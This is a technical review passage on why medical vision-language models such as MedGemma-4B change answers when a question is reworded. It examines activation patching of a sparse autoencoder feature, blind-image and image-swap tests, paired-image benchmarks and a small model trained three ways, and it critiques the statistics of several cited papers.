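A narrow initial margin doesn't explain why MedGemma-4B answered "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" differently. Its margin fell from 8.75 to −0.625, which cut the probability of "yes" from 99.98% to 35%. This shift of 9.375 is almost six times the average. Under the table's assumption that shifts follow a bell curve, a rewording would flip such a confident answer about once in 100,000 attempts, though extreme shifts may be more common in practice.

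Entropy would also be an unreliable warning here. It is 0.65 for the second wording, which would attract attention, but only 0.002 for the first, so a radiologist who used the first wording would see no sign of trouble.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. As a model processes a question, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of changes to the hidden state, and an activation, which sets the strength of that pattern. Researchers work out what a feature represents by checking which inputs activate it, so any name they give it is an interpretation.

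Their autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active for a typical token. It belongs to Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its general-purpose Gemma models, but it also reconstructed MedGemma's hidden states almost perfectly. They applied it at layer 17 of 34 in MedGemma-4B, to the last token before the answer. Feature 3818 had an activation of 0 for the first wording of the effusion question and 268 for the second.

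That difference could be a side effect of the rewording with no influence on the answer. Activation patching tests this by changing part of the hidden state and letting the rest of the computation continue. Here the researchers ran the model on the second wording and removed the change in Feature 3818:

x_patched = x_para − (f_para − f_orig) · d

where x_para is the hidden state for the paraphrase, f_para and f_orig are the feature's activations for the two wordings, and d is its direction. The margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0, so the answer returned to "yes". This recovered 28% of the 9.375 shift, which leaves most of it unexplained.

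For comparison, patching ten other features recovered 8% on average. This control is weak because the researchers chose features that had barely changed between the two wordings, so there was little to undo. Changing the hidden state by an equal amount in a random direction would have been a fairer test.

### The 158 flips

In the April 2026 version of PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan report patching the same feature in 158 clear-cut flips on Boston X-rays. These flips are separate from the 158 questions that gave the average shift of 1.63. Patching recovered 44.8% of the margin on average and reversed 23 flips, or 15%. It recovered more than half in 62 cases and less than a quarter in 43. The feature had usually changed much less in the cases with low recovery.

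Average recovery was between 40% and 48% for every group of findings, from an enlarged heart to a collapsed lung. This is consistent with a feature that responds more to a question's wording than to the finding it concerns.

Recovering much of a shift need not restore the original answer, so 45% of the margin can be recovered while only 15% of the flips reverse. If the margin was 1 for the original question and −3 for the paraphrase, undoing half of the shift gives −1, which is still "no". In at least 39 of the 62 cases where more than half of the margin was recovered, the answer did not flip back. This can only happen if the model was more confident in its answer to the paraphrase than to the original, so many of these flips started from a fairly weak answer.

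Patching moved the margin by 1.31 on average. Dividing that by 44.8% suggests a typical total shift of roughly 3, so the shift in the effusion example is extreme even among flips.

Suppressing Feature 3818 for every question made flips less common, while suppressing another feature of similar strength made almost no difference. This is further evidence that Feature 3818 affects answers. But it isn't the only feature that does, since suppressing any one of four others also reduced flips.

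### Two conflicting accounts of Feature 3818

Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the feature differently in two papers. In PSF-Med, they say it is active for formal questions and mostly inactive for casual ones, and that its activity makes the model more likely to answer "no". In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA*, the paper with the effusion example, they reject that explanation and say the feature is active for questions about whether a finding is present and inactive for questions about whether it can be excluded.

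The table gives the activations they report for different wordings, where X stands for a finding.

| Wording | *PSF-Med* | *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there evidence of X?" | 302–386 | 0–386 |
| "Is X present?" | 280–340 | 268 |
| "Does this show X?" | 0–50 | 296 |
| "Can you see X?" | 0–50 | 140–185 |
| "Can you exclude X?" | – | 0 |

The two papers conflict most clearly on "Does this show X?", which barely activates the feature in one and strongly activates it in the other. They may have used different images or findings, but a feature that tracked only formality shouldn't depend on those.

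Neither account fits all the examples. Both effusion questions are fairly formal and ask whether something is present, yet the activations were 0 and 268. In another pair, the feature was inactive for "Is there evidence of mass?" and had an activation of 140 for "Can you see a tumor?". The formality account predicts the opposite, and the presence account predicts activity for both. The model also gave the same answer to both questions, so a large change in the feature isn't enough to cause a flip.

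The evidence for the presence account comes from 16 questions about one X-ray, four in each of four groups. The formality account is somewhat better tested. "Any evidence of X here?" gave only 68, while "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" gave 342, so the word "evidence" alone doesn't activate the feature. But the two questions also differ in length and grammar.

It matters which account is right. A model needs to distinguish presence from exclusion to answer questions such as "Can you rule out an effusion?" correctly, so suppressing a feature that does this could cause errors. A feature that pushes the answer towards "no" because a question sounds formal only causes errors.

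The patching results don't depend on either account. They show that layer 17 contains a direction whose activation changes with some rewordings, and that undoing the change usually moves the margin part of the way back. It is still unclear what the direction represents. Testing this would require many images and findings, with people rating each question's formality separately from what it asks.

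The sensitivity to wording may start before layer 17. When the researchers trained small add-on modules to make the model consistent, those in layers 0 to 10 reduced the shifts more than those in layers 15 to 19.

### Question format and attention to the image

Asking a question in a different format is a larger change to its form. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied whether changing the format affects a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token. They had GPT-5.1 write open-ended, yes/no and multiple-choice versions of the same questions. For example, "What is the person near the garbage bin wearing?" could become "Is the person near the garbage bin wearing a coat?"

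Researchers traced attention through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 10,000 questions about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset. The object being asked about received 19% of the attention when questions were open-ended, about 12% when they were yes/no and about 13% when they were multiple-choice. On V*, a set of about 300 questions about small details in large images, the share fell by about half. The differences emerged mainly in the middle layers.

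The format also affected the answers. Of the GQA questions that they had answered correctly in the open-ended format, several models failed at least one of the yes/no and multiple-choice versions for more than 15%. Faulty rewriting may explain some of these failures. In samples checked by people, 3.5% of the yes/no versions and 5.2% of the multiple-choice versions were paired with incorrect answers.

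To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers increased attention during yes/no and multiple-choice questions to match the open-ended format. On V*, increasing attention to the whole image raised accuracy by 2.7 points for yes/no questions and 1.6 for multiple choice. On GQA, the gain was only about 0.2 points. Moving attention to the relevant object instead raised accuracy on V* by 2.0 points for yes/no and 2.9 for multiple choice, and on GQA by about 1.3.

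Fan and colleagues conclude that misdirected attention is the main cause of the inconsistency. Their experiment shows that attention can affect accuracy, but the gains are small compared with an inconsistency of more than 15%. The intervention was approximate, so it may have missed some of the effect. But it also used the known location of the relevant object to redirect attention, and this hint could improve accuracy even if the format had done no harm.

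Switching between yes/no and multiple-choice formats changes more than paraphrasing does, because a yes/no question suggests one possible answer and a multiple-choice question suggests several. The results therefore can't explain flips between two yes/no questions.

### Why attention is weak evidence

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B often attended to the relevant parts of altered pictures, such as an animal's legs, but gave the wrong count.

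In PSF-Med's sample of 200 X-rays, attention to the area that radiologists had marked was 41% lower for questions whose answers flipped than for those whose answers didn't. Low attention may cause flips, but a faint abnormality could also cause both the low attention and the flips.

Increasing attention to the image isn't always the best way to correct a bias. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered "yes" too often. In the last quarter of the model's layers, they moved attention from the tokens before the image, which include general instructions, to either the question or the image. Moving it to the question usually reduced the bias more.

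Patching gives more direct evidence, because it tests whether information in a hidden state affects the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one edited to change the correct count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. When the question was reworded as a command to count the legs, the model still gave the old answer for most of the edited pictures, so its answers were consistent across the two wordings but mostly wrong.

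The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict the count from the model's hidden states. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a classifier at some middle layer assigned more than 50% probability to the correct count. The information was present, but this alone doesn't show that the model used it.

To test that, they copied the last token's hidden state from the run with the edited picture into the run with the normal one. Copying it in the early and middle layers had little effect. At layer 27, about three quarters of the way through the network, the average effect on the margin between the two counts rose from 0.067 to 0.223. Copying it at the final layer, which transfers the full effect of the edit, gave 0.301. So in this model, visual information can be present well before it influences the answer much.

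*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) also concludes from tests of five models that expectations from language can override visual evidence. Neither study shows why rewording flips an answer. Copying hidden states between a model's runs on two wordings of a question about the same image could show where in the model the answers diverge.

### Can any of this identify a correlation in the training data?

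Patching can show that a feature affects an answer, but not how the model acquired the feature. The effect of Feature 3818 could therefore come from a correlation in MedGemma's medical training data, from unfamiliar wordings, or from associations the language model learned from ordinary text.

That last possibility is plausible because Google trained the autoencoder on general-purpose Gemma models, so the direction it identified probably existed before the medical training. Medical training may have connected that direction to the answer "no", or the connection may already have been there. Patching the feature in the corresponding general model, using the same X-rays and questions, would help show which. If the effect appeared only in MedGemma, the next step would be to count the answers to each type of phrasing in its medical training data.

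Comparing finished models gives only indirect evidence about the effect of training data, because models trained on different data usually differ in other ways too. Schmalfuss et al. tested 22 vision-language models in *PARC* and found "indications that prompt sensitivity is linked to training data". Chan and colleagues note that earlier work only tentatively attributes the bias towards "yes" to imbalanced training data, and their own experiments with attention don't test that explanation.

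Even if moving a model's hidden state along a single direction reverses flips, that doesn't show that wording correlations in the training data caused them. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* uses a small set of such directions to correct flips caused by blur and other image changes, where the wording stays the same. In FlipLens, moving the hidden state along one direction restores nearly all flipped answers, but the evidence about training data comes from comparing models whose training phrasings the researchers controlled.

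## How can one tell whether a model is using the image?

The most reliable test is to keep the question the same, change the part of the image that determines the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes. Removing the image is easier and often revealing, but the results depend on the test questions and on how one removes it. Giving the same answer when a question is reworded isn't by itself evidence that a model is using the image, because a model that always answers "yes" does this too.

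### Removing the image

Leading models score surprisingly well on many visual benchmarks without the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four such models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. They defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images

The models' average scores were between 70% and 80%. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

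The mirage score counts lucky guesses against a model. A model that answers 90% of balanced yes/no questions correctly with the image, and guesses at random without it, has a mirage score of 50/90, or 56%. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, for a mirage score of 71%. If every question has five options, random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a model without the images.

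The same researchers showed that a model can score highly from text cues alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's hidden test set, it outscored every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

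This means a high score on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray, but it doesn't show that the leading models relied on the same cues. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because they had not practised on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. However, three models guessing independently among five options would produce at least one correct answer on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method would discard about half of a flawless benchmark. Every compared model also got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so one that ignored the images and repeated those answers would score zero. This helps explain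 why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA.

The question wording in other benchmarks reveals much less about the answers. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each one. Gemini based three of them on the image's original question and wrote the fourth from the image alone. Without the images, six open models answered 1% to 9% of the new questions correctly. On the original questions, they scored 40% to 69% with the images and 5% to 9% without, so each model's score without the images was at most about 23% of its score with them.

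The models were smaller than those in *Mirage*, but the question format probably matters more. Scores as low as 1% imply that the models had to write their own answers, since guessing among a few options would score higher. A model that declines to answer without an image also scores zero, so a low blind score doesn't prove that the wording contains no cues.

Singla and colleagues also compared accuracy across the four kinds of question with the images present. Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal's from 49.8% to 10.0%. The four versions are not paraphrases, because they ask different things and have different answers, although the researchers describe phrasing as the variable they controlled. Accuracy may have dropped simply because the new questions are harder.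 Gemini also made more errors on them. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers to the questions it wrote from the image alone, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three kinds.

The clearest evidence linking a high blind score to training comes from pathology. Zhang and colleagues, in the study that also measured the effect of paraphrasing, gave 1,227 multiple-choice questions to SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about microscope slides. It answered 74.82% correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of five questions. Giving it the wrong slide also made no measurable difference.

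Qwen2.5-7B, the language model inside SlideChat, scored 43.52% on the same questions without a slide, compared with 40.7% for always choosing the most common answer letter. SlideChat's additional training therefore raised its score without a slide by about 31 points, which the researchers attribute to regularities in its instruction data. Benchmarks of this kind typically draw on the same collection of slides as the training data, so the regularities may not hold elsewhere. A second assistant, WSI-LLaVA, lost a few points without the slide, so it did use the slide to some extent.

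### Blank, scrambled and missing images

Researchers can withhold an image in several ways, and these can give contradictory results. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 400 medical questions, including CORAL, a version they trained to rely more on images. They replaced each image with a uniform grey one, scrambled it by rearranging small patches, or left it out of the input.

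| Version | Real image | Grey image | Scrambled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Further trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Further trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The original model scores 13.0 points higher with the real image than with a grey one, and the model trained on image questions scores 12.5 points higher. When the real image is compared with no image, the gain is 22.0 points for the original model but only 4.0 for the other. The original model may have been more inclined to decline to answer when it had no image, which would count as a wrong answer. A grey image is also an unusual input, and a model might treat it as a scan in which nothing is wrong.

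The instructions also affect the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without comment. They suggest that a model responding as if an image were present draws on patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. Whatever the explanation, a test that asks the model to guess can underestimate how much of its ordinary score comes from text.

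Models seldom point out that an image is missing, so a fluent description of an image is not evidence that the model used one. The same study put 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" to leading models with no image attached. On average, the models described nonexistent visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base answers on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

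Accuracy can also rise while answers become less sensitive to the image. In the experiment by Zafar and colleagues, the original model gave the same answer to the real and scrambled images for 51.8% of questions. This share rose to 60.3% after training on image questions and to 69.8% for CORAL, the most accurate version. Matching answers are not always a fault, since a scrambled image keeps its colours and textures, which can be enough to recognise a stained tissue slide.

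Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* gives matching figures for the first three versions, taken from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, but describes the altered images as mismatched rather than scrambled. It highlights that the version trained on text scored 65% on pathology questions with the altered images and 56% with the correct ones. If that result comes from 100 questions, as in the later paper, the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

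### Showing a different image

A blank image is unusual input, so another test swaps in a different real image. Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one whose recorded answer was different. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones.

This suggests that the models rely less on medical images, but the two kinds of swap may not be equally severe. The researchers chose the replacements with CLIP, a general-purpose model that probably represents most chest X-rays similarly. Each replacement image's recorded answer also appears to be for that image's own question. If so, a swap may not change the answer to the question being asked.

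The same difficulty affects swap sensitivity, the share of questions whose answer changes when a different image is shown. Suppose a finding is present in a fraction π of X-rays, and a tester replaces each X-ray with one from a random other patient. The correct answer then changes for 2π(1 − π) of the questions, which is 50% for a finding present in half of the X-rays but only 18% for one present in a tenth. A perfect model would have a swap sensitivity of 18% in the second case, so a low value doesn't by itself mean a model isn't using the image.

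### Do stable answers come from the image?

In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared three models on 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present in a Boston chest X-ray. They measured text-only agreement by replacing the X-ray with a uniform grey image, and swap sensitivity by replacing it with another patient's, chosen at random.

| Model | Flip rate | Text-only agreement | Swap sensitivity |
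|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B flipped its answers about half as often as MedGemma-4B, but its answers depended less on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that some of the 27B model's consistency may come from the text, and suggest a trade-off between consistency and visual grounding in current models.

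Three models are too few to establish a trade-off, and CheXagent doesn't fit it, because it flipped the most but its answers depended less on the image than MedGemma-4B's did. The paper's main results for the Boston X-rays also reverse the order of the two MedGemma models, with the larger one changing its answer for 10.6% of paraphrases and the smaller one for 6.7%. Consistency and dependence on the image can also improve together. When the researchers suppressed Feature 3818 in MedGemma-4B, its flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8% and its text-only agreement fell from 66.4% to 63.1%.

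The right swap sensitivity is also unclear, because it depends on how common the findings are. A perfect model would have MedGemma-27B's 19.6% if the findings were present in 11% of X-rays, and MedGemma-4B's 30.8% if they were present in 19%. The larger model responds less to the image, but without knowing that rate, one can't tell which model responds too little or too much.

### A four-way classification

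In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan combine the two tests for each question, checking whether the model gives the same answer to every paraphrase and whether the answer changes when they remove the image.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every paraphrase | "Ideal" | "Dangerous" |
| Different answer to at least one paraphrase | "Fragile" | "Worst" |

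They applied this to MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Rad, and three versions of these models with adapters, small add-on modules trained to make answers consistent. Two of the three were versions of MedGemma-4B, one with adapters in five layers and one with adapters in all 34. They used two sets of questions. The first came from MIMIC-CXR and had about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The second was the 861 PadChest questions on which MedGemma-4B flips so often, and the correct answer was "yes" for 81% of them.

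LLaVA-Rad without an adapter is the extreme case, with a flip rate of only 1.5% on PadChest. But 98.5% of its answers were "dangerous", meaning they were stable and stayed the same without the image. Its accuracy was 82.6%, hardly better than the 81% it would have scored by always answering "yes". Someone who checked only its consistency and accuracy might have approved it for use.

Removing the image usually changed LLaVA-Rad's probabilities for "yes" and "no", but rarely by enough to change the answer. Text-only agreement can't detect such shifts, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure may overstate how much a model relies on text.

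Dangerous answers also tend to come with high confidence. Across the PadChest results, their average entropy was lower than that of fragile answers. Withholding uncertain answers would therefore remove many that depend on the image and keep those that don't.

### Agreement has a floor

Text-only agreement can be high even when a model uses the image perfectly. Suppose a model always answers correctly when it has the X-ray and says "yes" to every question when it doesn't. If 81% of the correct answers are "yes", its answers with and without the image will match 81% of the time. If it said "no" without the image instead, they would match only 19% of the time, although it would read X-rays just as well.

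The text-only agreement of a perfect model equals its accuracy without the image. The easier the answers are to guess from the questions, the less the model seems to use the image. On a balanced set such as the MIMIC-CXR questions, a perfect model that always gives the same answer without the image has an agreement of 50%. The five models had higher agreement, between 55% and 81%, so the balanced set gives better evidence that they did not use some images.

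On PadChest, the floor is far higher than 81%. The paper reports how many answers fell into each of the four groups and how accurate they were with the image, which is enough to calculate the models' blind accuracy. With only two possible answers, an answer that changes when the image is removed must switch between right and wrong. For example, MedGemma-4B had 80 "ideal" answers, all of which changed when the image was removed. Only 5 were right with the image, so the other 75 were right without it.

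| Model | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without the image (calculated) | Text-only agreement (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.3% | 98% | 43% |
| MedGemma-4B, adapters in five layers | 71.7% | 98% | 72% |
| MedGemma-4B, adapters in all layers | 41.5% | 62% | 79% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.6% | 82% | 99% |
| LLaVA-Rad with adapter | 61.7% | 96% | 65% |

Four of the five models did much better without the X-rays than with them. Always answering "yes" would score 81%, so MedGemma-4B's blind score of 98% means it also identified most of the questions whose answer was "no" from their text. A model that gave the same blind answers but answered every question correctly with the X-rays would have a text-only agreement of 98%.

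The wording of the questions may therefore reveal the answers. In the paper's examples, the question answered "no" asks about "any acute abnormality", while others, answered "yes", name a specific finding or device. If that pattern holds throughout the set, the kind of question almost determines the answer. Another possibility is that some recorded answers are wrong, since the researchers' laboratory has disclosed such errors in some of its earlier scripts.

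The names of the four groups are misleading on PadChest, where only 0% to 26% of the "ideal" answers were correct, compared with 55% to 99.6% of the "dangerous" ones. An answer can depend on the image and still be wrong if the model misreads the image or reacts to something irrelevant in it.

The paper's swap test, which replaced each X-ray with five random others, supports the same point. Between 78% and 97% of "dangerous" answers stayed the same, suggesting that the images had little influence on them. But 26% to 77% of the "ideal" answers also stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset. Some of those must have depended on the presence of an X-ray rather than on what it showed, although the correct answer will have been the same for some of the replacement X-rays.

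### A correlation that is partly arithmetic

Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the share of dangerous answers. They conclude that training for consistency tends to make models rely less on the image.

Much of this correlation follows from the definitions. Dangerous answers are a subset of stable answers, so a model with a flip rate of 80% can't have more than 20% dangerous answers. Suppose that 75% of every model's stable answers stayed the same without the image, so that consistency was unrelated to ignoring the image. For a flip rate F, the share of dangerous answers would be 0.75 × (1 − F), and the correlation would still be −1.

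A fairer comparison divides the dangerous answers by all stable answers instead of by all questions. The table does this with the paper's counts.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR flip rate | MIMIC-CXR stable answers unchanged without the image | PadChest flip rate | PadChest stable answers unchanged without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 45% (25 of 56) | 81.7% | 49% (78 of 158) |
| MedGemma-4B, adapters in five layers | 20.4% | 73% (57 of 78) | 43.6% | 95% (463 of 486) |
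| MedGemma-4B, adapters in all layers | 4.1% | 82% (77 of 94) | 23.8% | 80% (523 of 656) |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 94% (51 of 54) | 1.5% | 100% (721 of 721) |
| LLaVA-Rad with adapter | 21.8% | 72% (44 of 61) | 25.4% | 60% (327 of 546) |

The correlation with the flip rate is now about −0.57, which could be chance with only ten points. On MIMIC-CXR, adapter training raised the share of stable answers that did not depend on the image from 45% to 73% and 82% for MedGemma-4B, but lowered it from 94% to 72% for LLaVA-Rad. The flip rate fell in both families, so training for consistency can either reduce or increase a model's reliance on the image.

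There may still be a real relationship. When text-only agreement is measured over all the questions, whether or not their answers were stable, the flip rate doesn't limit it in the same way, and the correlation between the two is about −0.83. But this correlation depends heavily on the two most extreme results, both from the PadChest set with its revealing questions, and it weakens to about −0.49 without them. The ten results also come from only two families of models, so they aren't independent.

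### Pairing images with opposite answers

A test can prevent a model from scoring points without using the image by asking the same question about two images with different correct answers, and counting the pair as correct only if both answers are right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it gets at most one right. The pairs that Goyal and colleagues built for VQA v2 suit this test when both images are correctly labelled.

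Suppose a model reads the images correctly for a fraction g of the pairs and gives the same answer for both images in the rest. Its accuracy on single questions is g + (1 − g)/2, because it gets half of the remaining questions right, but its accuracy on pairs is g. A model with g = 40% therefore scores 70% on single questions and 40% on pairs. Random guessing can raise pair accuracy above g, since a model that picks between the two answers at random for each image gets both right a quarter of the time.

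*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the idea to two images and two questions, with answers that alternate. For example, the answer to one question might be "yes" for the first image and "no" for the second, while the answers to the other question are reversed. A model gets a point for group accuracy only if it answers all four correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16 with yes/no questions.

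To build the benchmark, the researchers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP or a similar model had confused. They gave the captions to ChatGPT, asked for questions that would distinguish the two images, and kept only the questions whose answers two people agreed on.

*NaturalBench* was also checked for text cues that could help a model answer. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on half of the questions and answers without any images, still did no better than chance on the other half. The same kind of fine-tuning raised it well above chance on six earlier benchmarks, where it sometimes matched a small vision-language model trained with the images. People scored above 90% on *NaturalBench*, while GPT-4o, one of the best models tested in 2024, was more than 50 points behind. The models often gave the same answer for both images.

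A model that fails a pair may have ignored the images, or it may have processed both and missed the difference. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tries to distinguish these two failures. Its benchmark pairs an ordinary picture with an edited one that violates a common expectation, such as the usual number of parts. It separates wrong answers that match the expectation from other wrong answers. A model that gives the expected count for an altered object is probably relying on what it learned in training, while one that gives some other wrong count has more likely misread the picture.

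### Erasing the finding

Two chest X-rays that are identical except for one disease are hard to find, so researchers have started to make such pairs by editing images. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) took 219 medical images in which experts had outlined a lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour. Gurram used software to erase the lesion and fill the gap to match the surroundings. As a control, the same software was used to erase a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. The question was the same for both versions.

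The evidence sensitivity gap compares how often the model reacts to each edit:

gap = P(model denies the finding or refers the case | lesion erased) − P(model denies the finding or refers the case | other patch erased)

The gap is zero for a model that always says "yes", always says "no" or always refers the case to a doctor. It is also zero for a model that reacts to the signs of editing but not to the missing lesion. Swapping the whole image can't rule out that possibility, because it changes everything at once.

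Nine leading models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions, with gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results show why the control is needed. It looked better than any of the nine because it reported only 5.5% of the erased lesions, but it also missed most of the lesions that were still there, and its gap was just 0.15.

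The control matters even more for models trained on edited images. When Gurram trained a small model on images with erased lesions but no control edits, it learned to treat traces of editing as evidence that the lesion was gone. In a test where unfamiliar software had edited another part of the image, the model wrongly reported 43% of the intact lesions as absent.

The main uncertainty is whether the edits fully removed the lesions. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images were edited, reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so some of the models' "false" reports may have been reasonable. The nine models reported findings in only 9% to 31% of unedited healthy images, which also suggests that the erased images often still contained something suspicious. The erasures were most convincing in colonoscopy, where the leading models still reported 45% of the erased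 polyps.

Paired and edited images can expose a content cue, but they can miss a form cue if the wording is always the same. A tester could catch both by asking about two X-rays, one with an enlarged heart and one without, in both formal and casual language. A model that answers "yes" whenever the question mentions cardiomegaly or a big heart gets two of the four answers right, as does a model that answers "no" to formal questions and "yes" to casual ones. To get all four right consistently, a model has to use the image and interpret both wordings correctly.

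## Is a wording shortcut more harmful than training on too few phrasings?

A strong wording shortcut is probably more harmful than training on too few phrasings. In the one experiment that compares the two directly, a small chest X-ray model lost twice as much accuracy when the tone of each training question gave away the answer as when all the questions had the same phrasing. However, most of the increase in flips, where rewording a question changes the model's answer, appeared with the single phrasing. The experiment also tested only a cue in the form of the questions. A cue in their content could do more damage without causing any flips.

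### One model trained three ways

The model in that experiment, saillab's FlipLens, answers yes/no questions about 14 findings. Google's MedSigLIP, an image encoder that stays unchanged during training, converts the X-ray into numbers, and a small decoder based on Google's Gemma 3 gives the answer. The file of trained weights is 56.3 MB, which can hold about 14 to 28 million parameters, depending on the number format. MedGemma-4B has about 4 billion.

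The laboratory trained three versions eight times each, using a different random seed for each run. The broad version used every available paraphrase, the single-phrasing version used only one phrasing, and in the tied version the formality of the question was correlated with the answer.

| Version | Flip rate | Flip rate on unseen phrasings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 4.8% | 26.6% | 75.3% |
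| Single-phrasing | 67.1% | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Tied | 88.4% | 87.4% | 58.1% |

To test unseen phrasings, the laboratory trained on half of its paraphrases and tested on the 24 in the other half. The broad version's flip rate was more than five times as high in this test, so much of its earlier stability came from having trained on the same wordings. The flip rates of the other two versions barely changed, because almost every wording was already new to the single-phrasing version, and the tied version could respond to a question's tone even when the exact wording was new.

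The model card doesn't specify whether these are pairwise or per-question flip rates, and Sadanandan and Behzadan use both elsewhere. The rates are unlikely to be shares of all possible pairs of wordings. If a model answers a yes/no question in 24 phrasings, at most 144 of the 276 pairs of answers (52%) can differ, which happens when it answers yes to 12 phrasings and no to 12. A rate of 87.4% must therefore be per question or come from comparing each paraphrase with one original wording. If it is per question, it isn't comparable with the pairwise rates of larger models.

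### Why all three versions score 50% without the image

Because "yes" and "no" are equally common for each finding, the three versions scored between 49.4% and 50.7% without the image, depending on the seed.

The tied version had learned to answer from tone, but tone predicted the answer only in its training data. Suppose a test has 100 formal and 100 casual questions about pleural effusion, and "yes" is correct for half of each. A model that answers "no" to every formal question and "yes" to every casual one gets 50 of each right, or 50% overall.

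The laboratory correctly concludes that none of the versions could exploit a tendency towards one answer on this blind test. The versions may still have relied on the wording, because a model that answers entirely from tone scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

### How firm the ordering is

Random variation between training runs is very unlikely to explain the differences in flip rates. Each version was trained eight times, so any two versions can be compared across 64 pairs of runs. The broad version flipped less than each of the others in all 64 pairs. The tied version flipped more than the single-phrasing version in 63 of 64, based on the reported Cliff's delta of 0.97 (the share of pairs that go one way minus the share that go the other). If the tied and single-phrasing versions were equally unstable, a difference this consistent would arise about three times in 10,000.

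The result could still have depended on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". A model can give higher margins to X-rays with a finding than to those without it, yet answer "yes" to almost all of them because nearly every margin is above zero. The model card describes a model that used the images and a blind model. Both had an accuracy of about 50%, but their AUROCs for telling the two kinds of X-ray apart were 0.604 and 0.500, respectively. The laboratory therefore moved the cutoff to 17 positions, up to two standard deviations of the margin in either direction. The three versions kept the same order at every position.

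Shifting the hidden state along a single direction, at the position where the model gives its answer, restored 98% to 100% of the flipped answers and changed no more than 0.6% of the others. A random direction restored at most 2%. In MedGemma-4B, by comparison, patching one feature reversed only 15% of flips. FlipLens's encoder never receives the question, so the image information is identical for every wording and the flip must arise in the decoder. But a wording shortcut and a lack of varied phrasings in training could both act along the same direction, so this result doesn't distinguish between them.

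### A wrong rule or no rule

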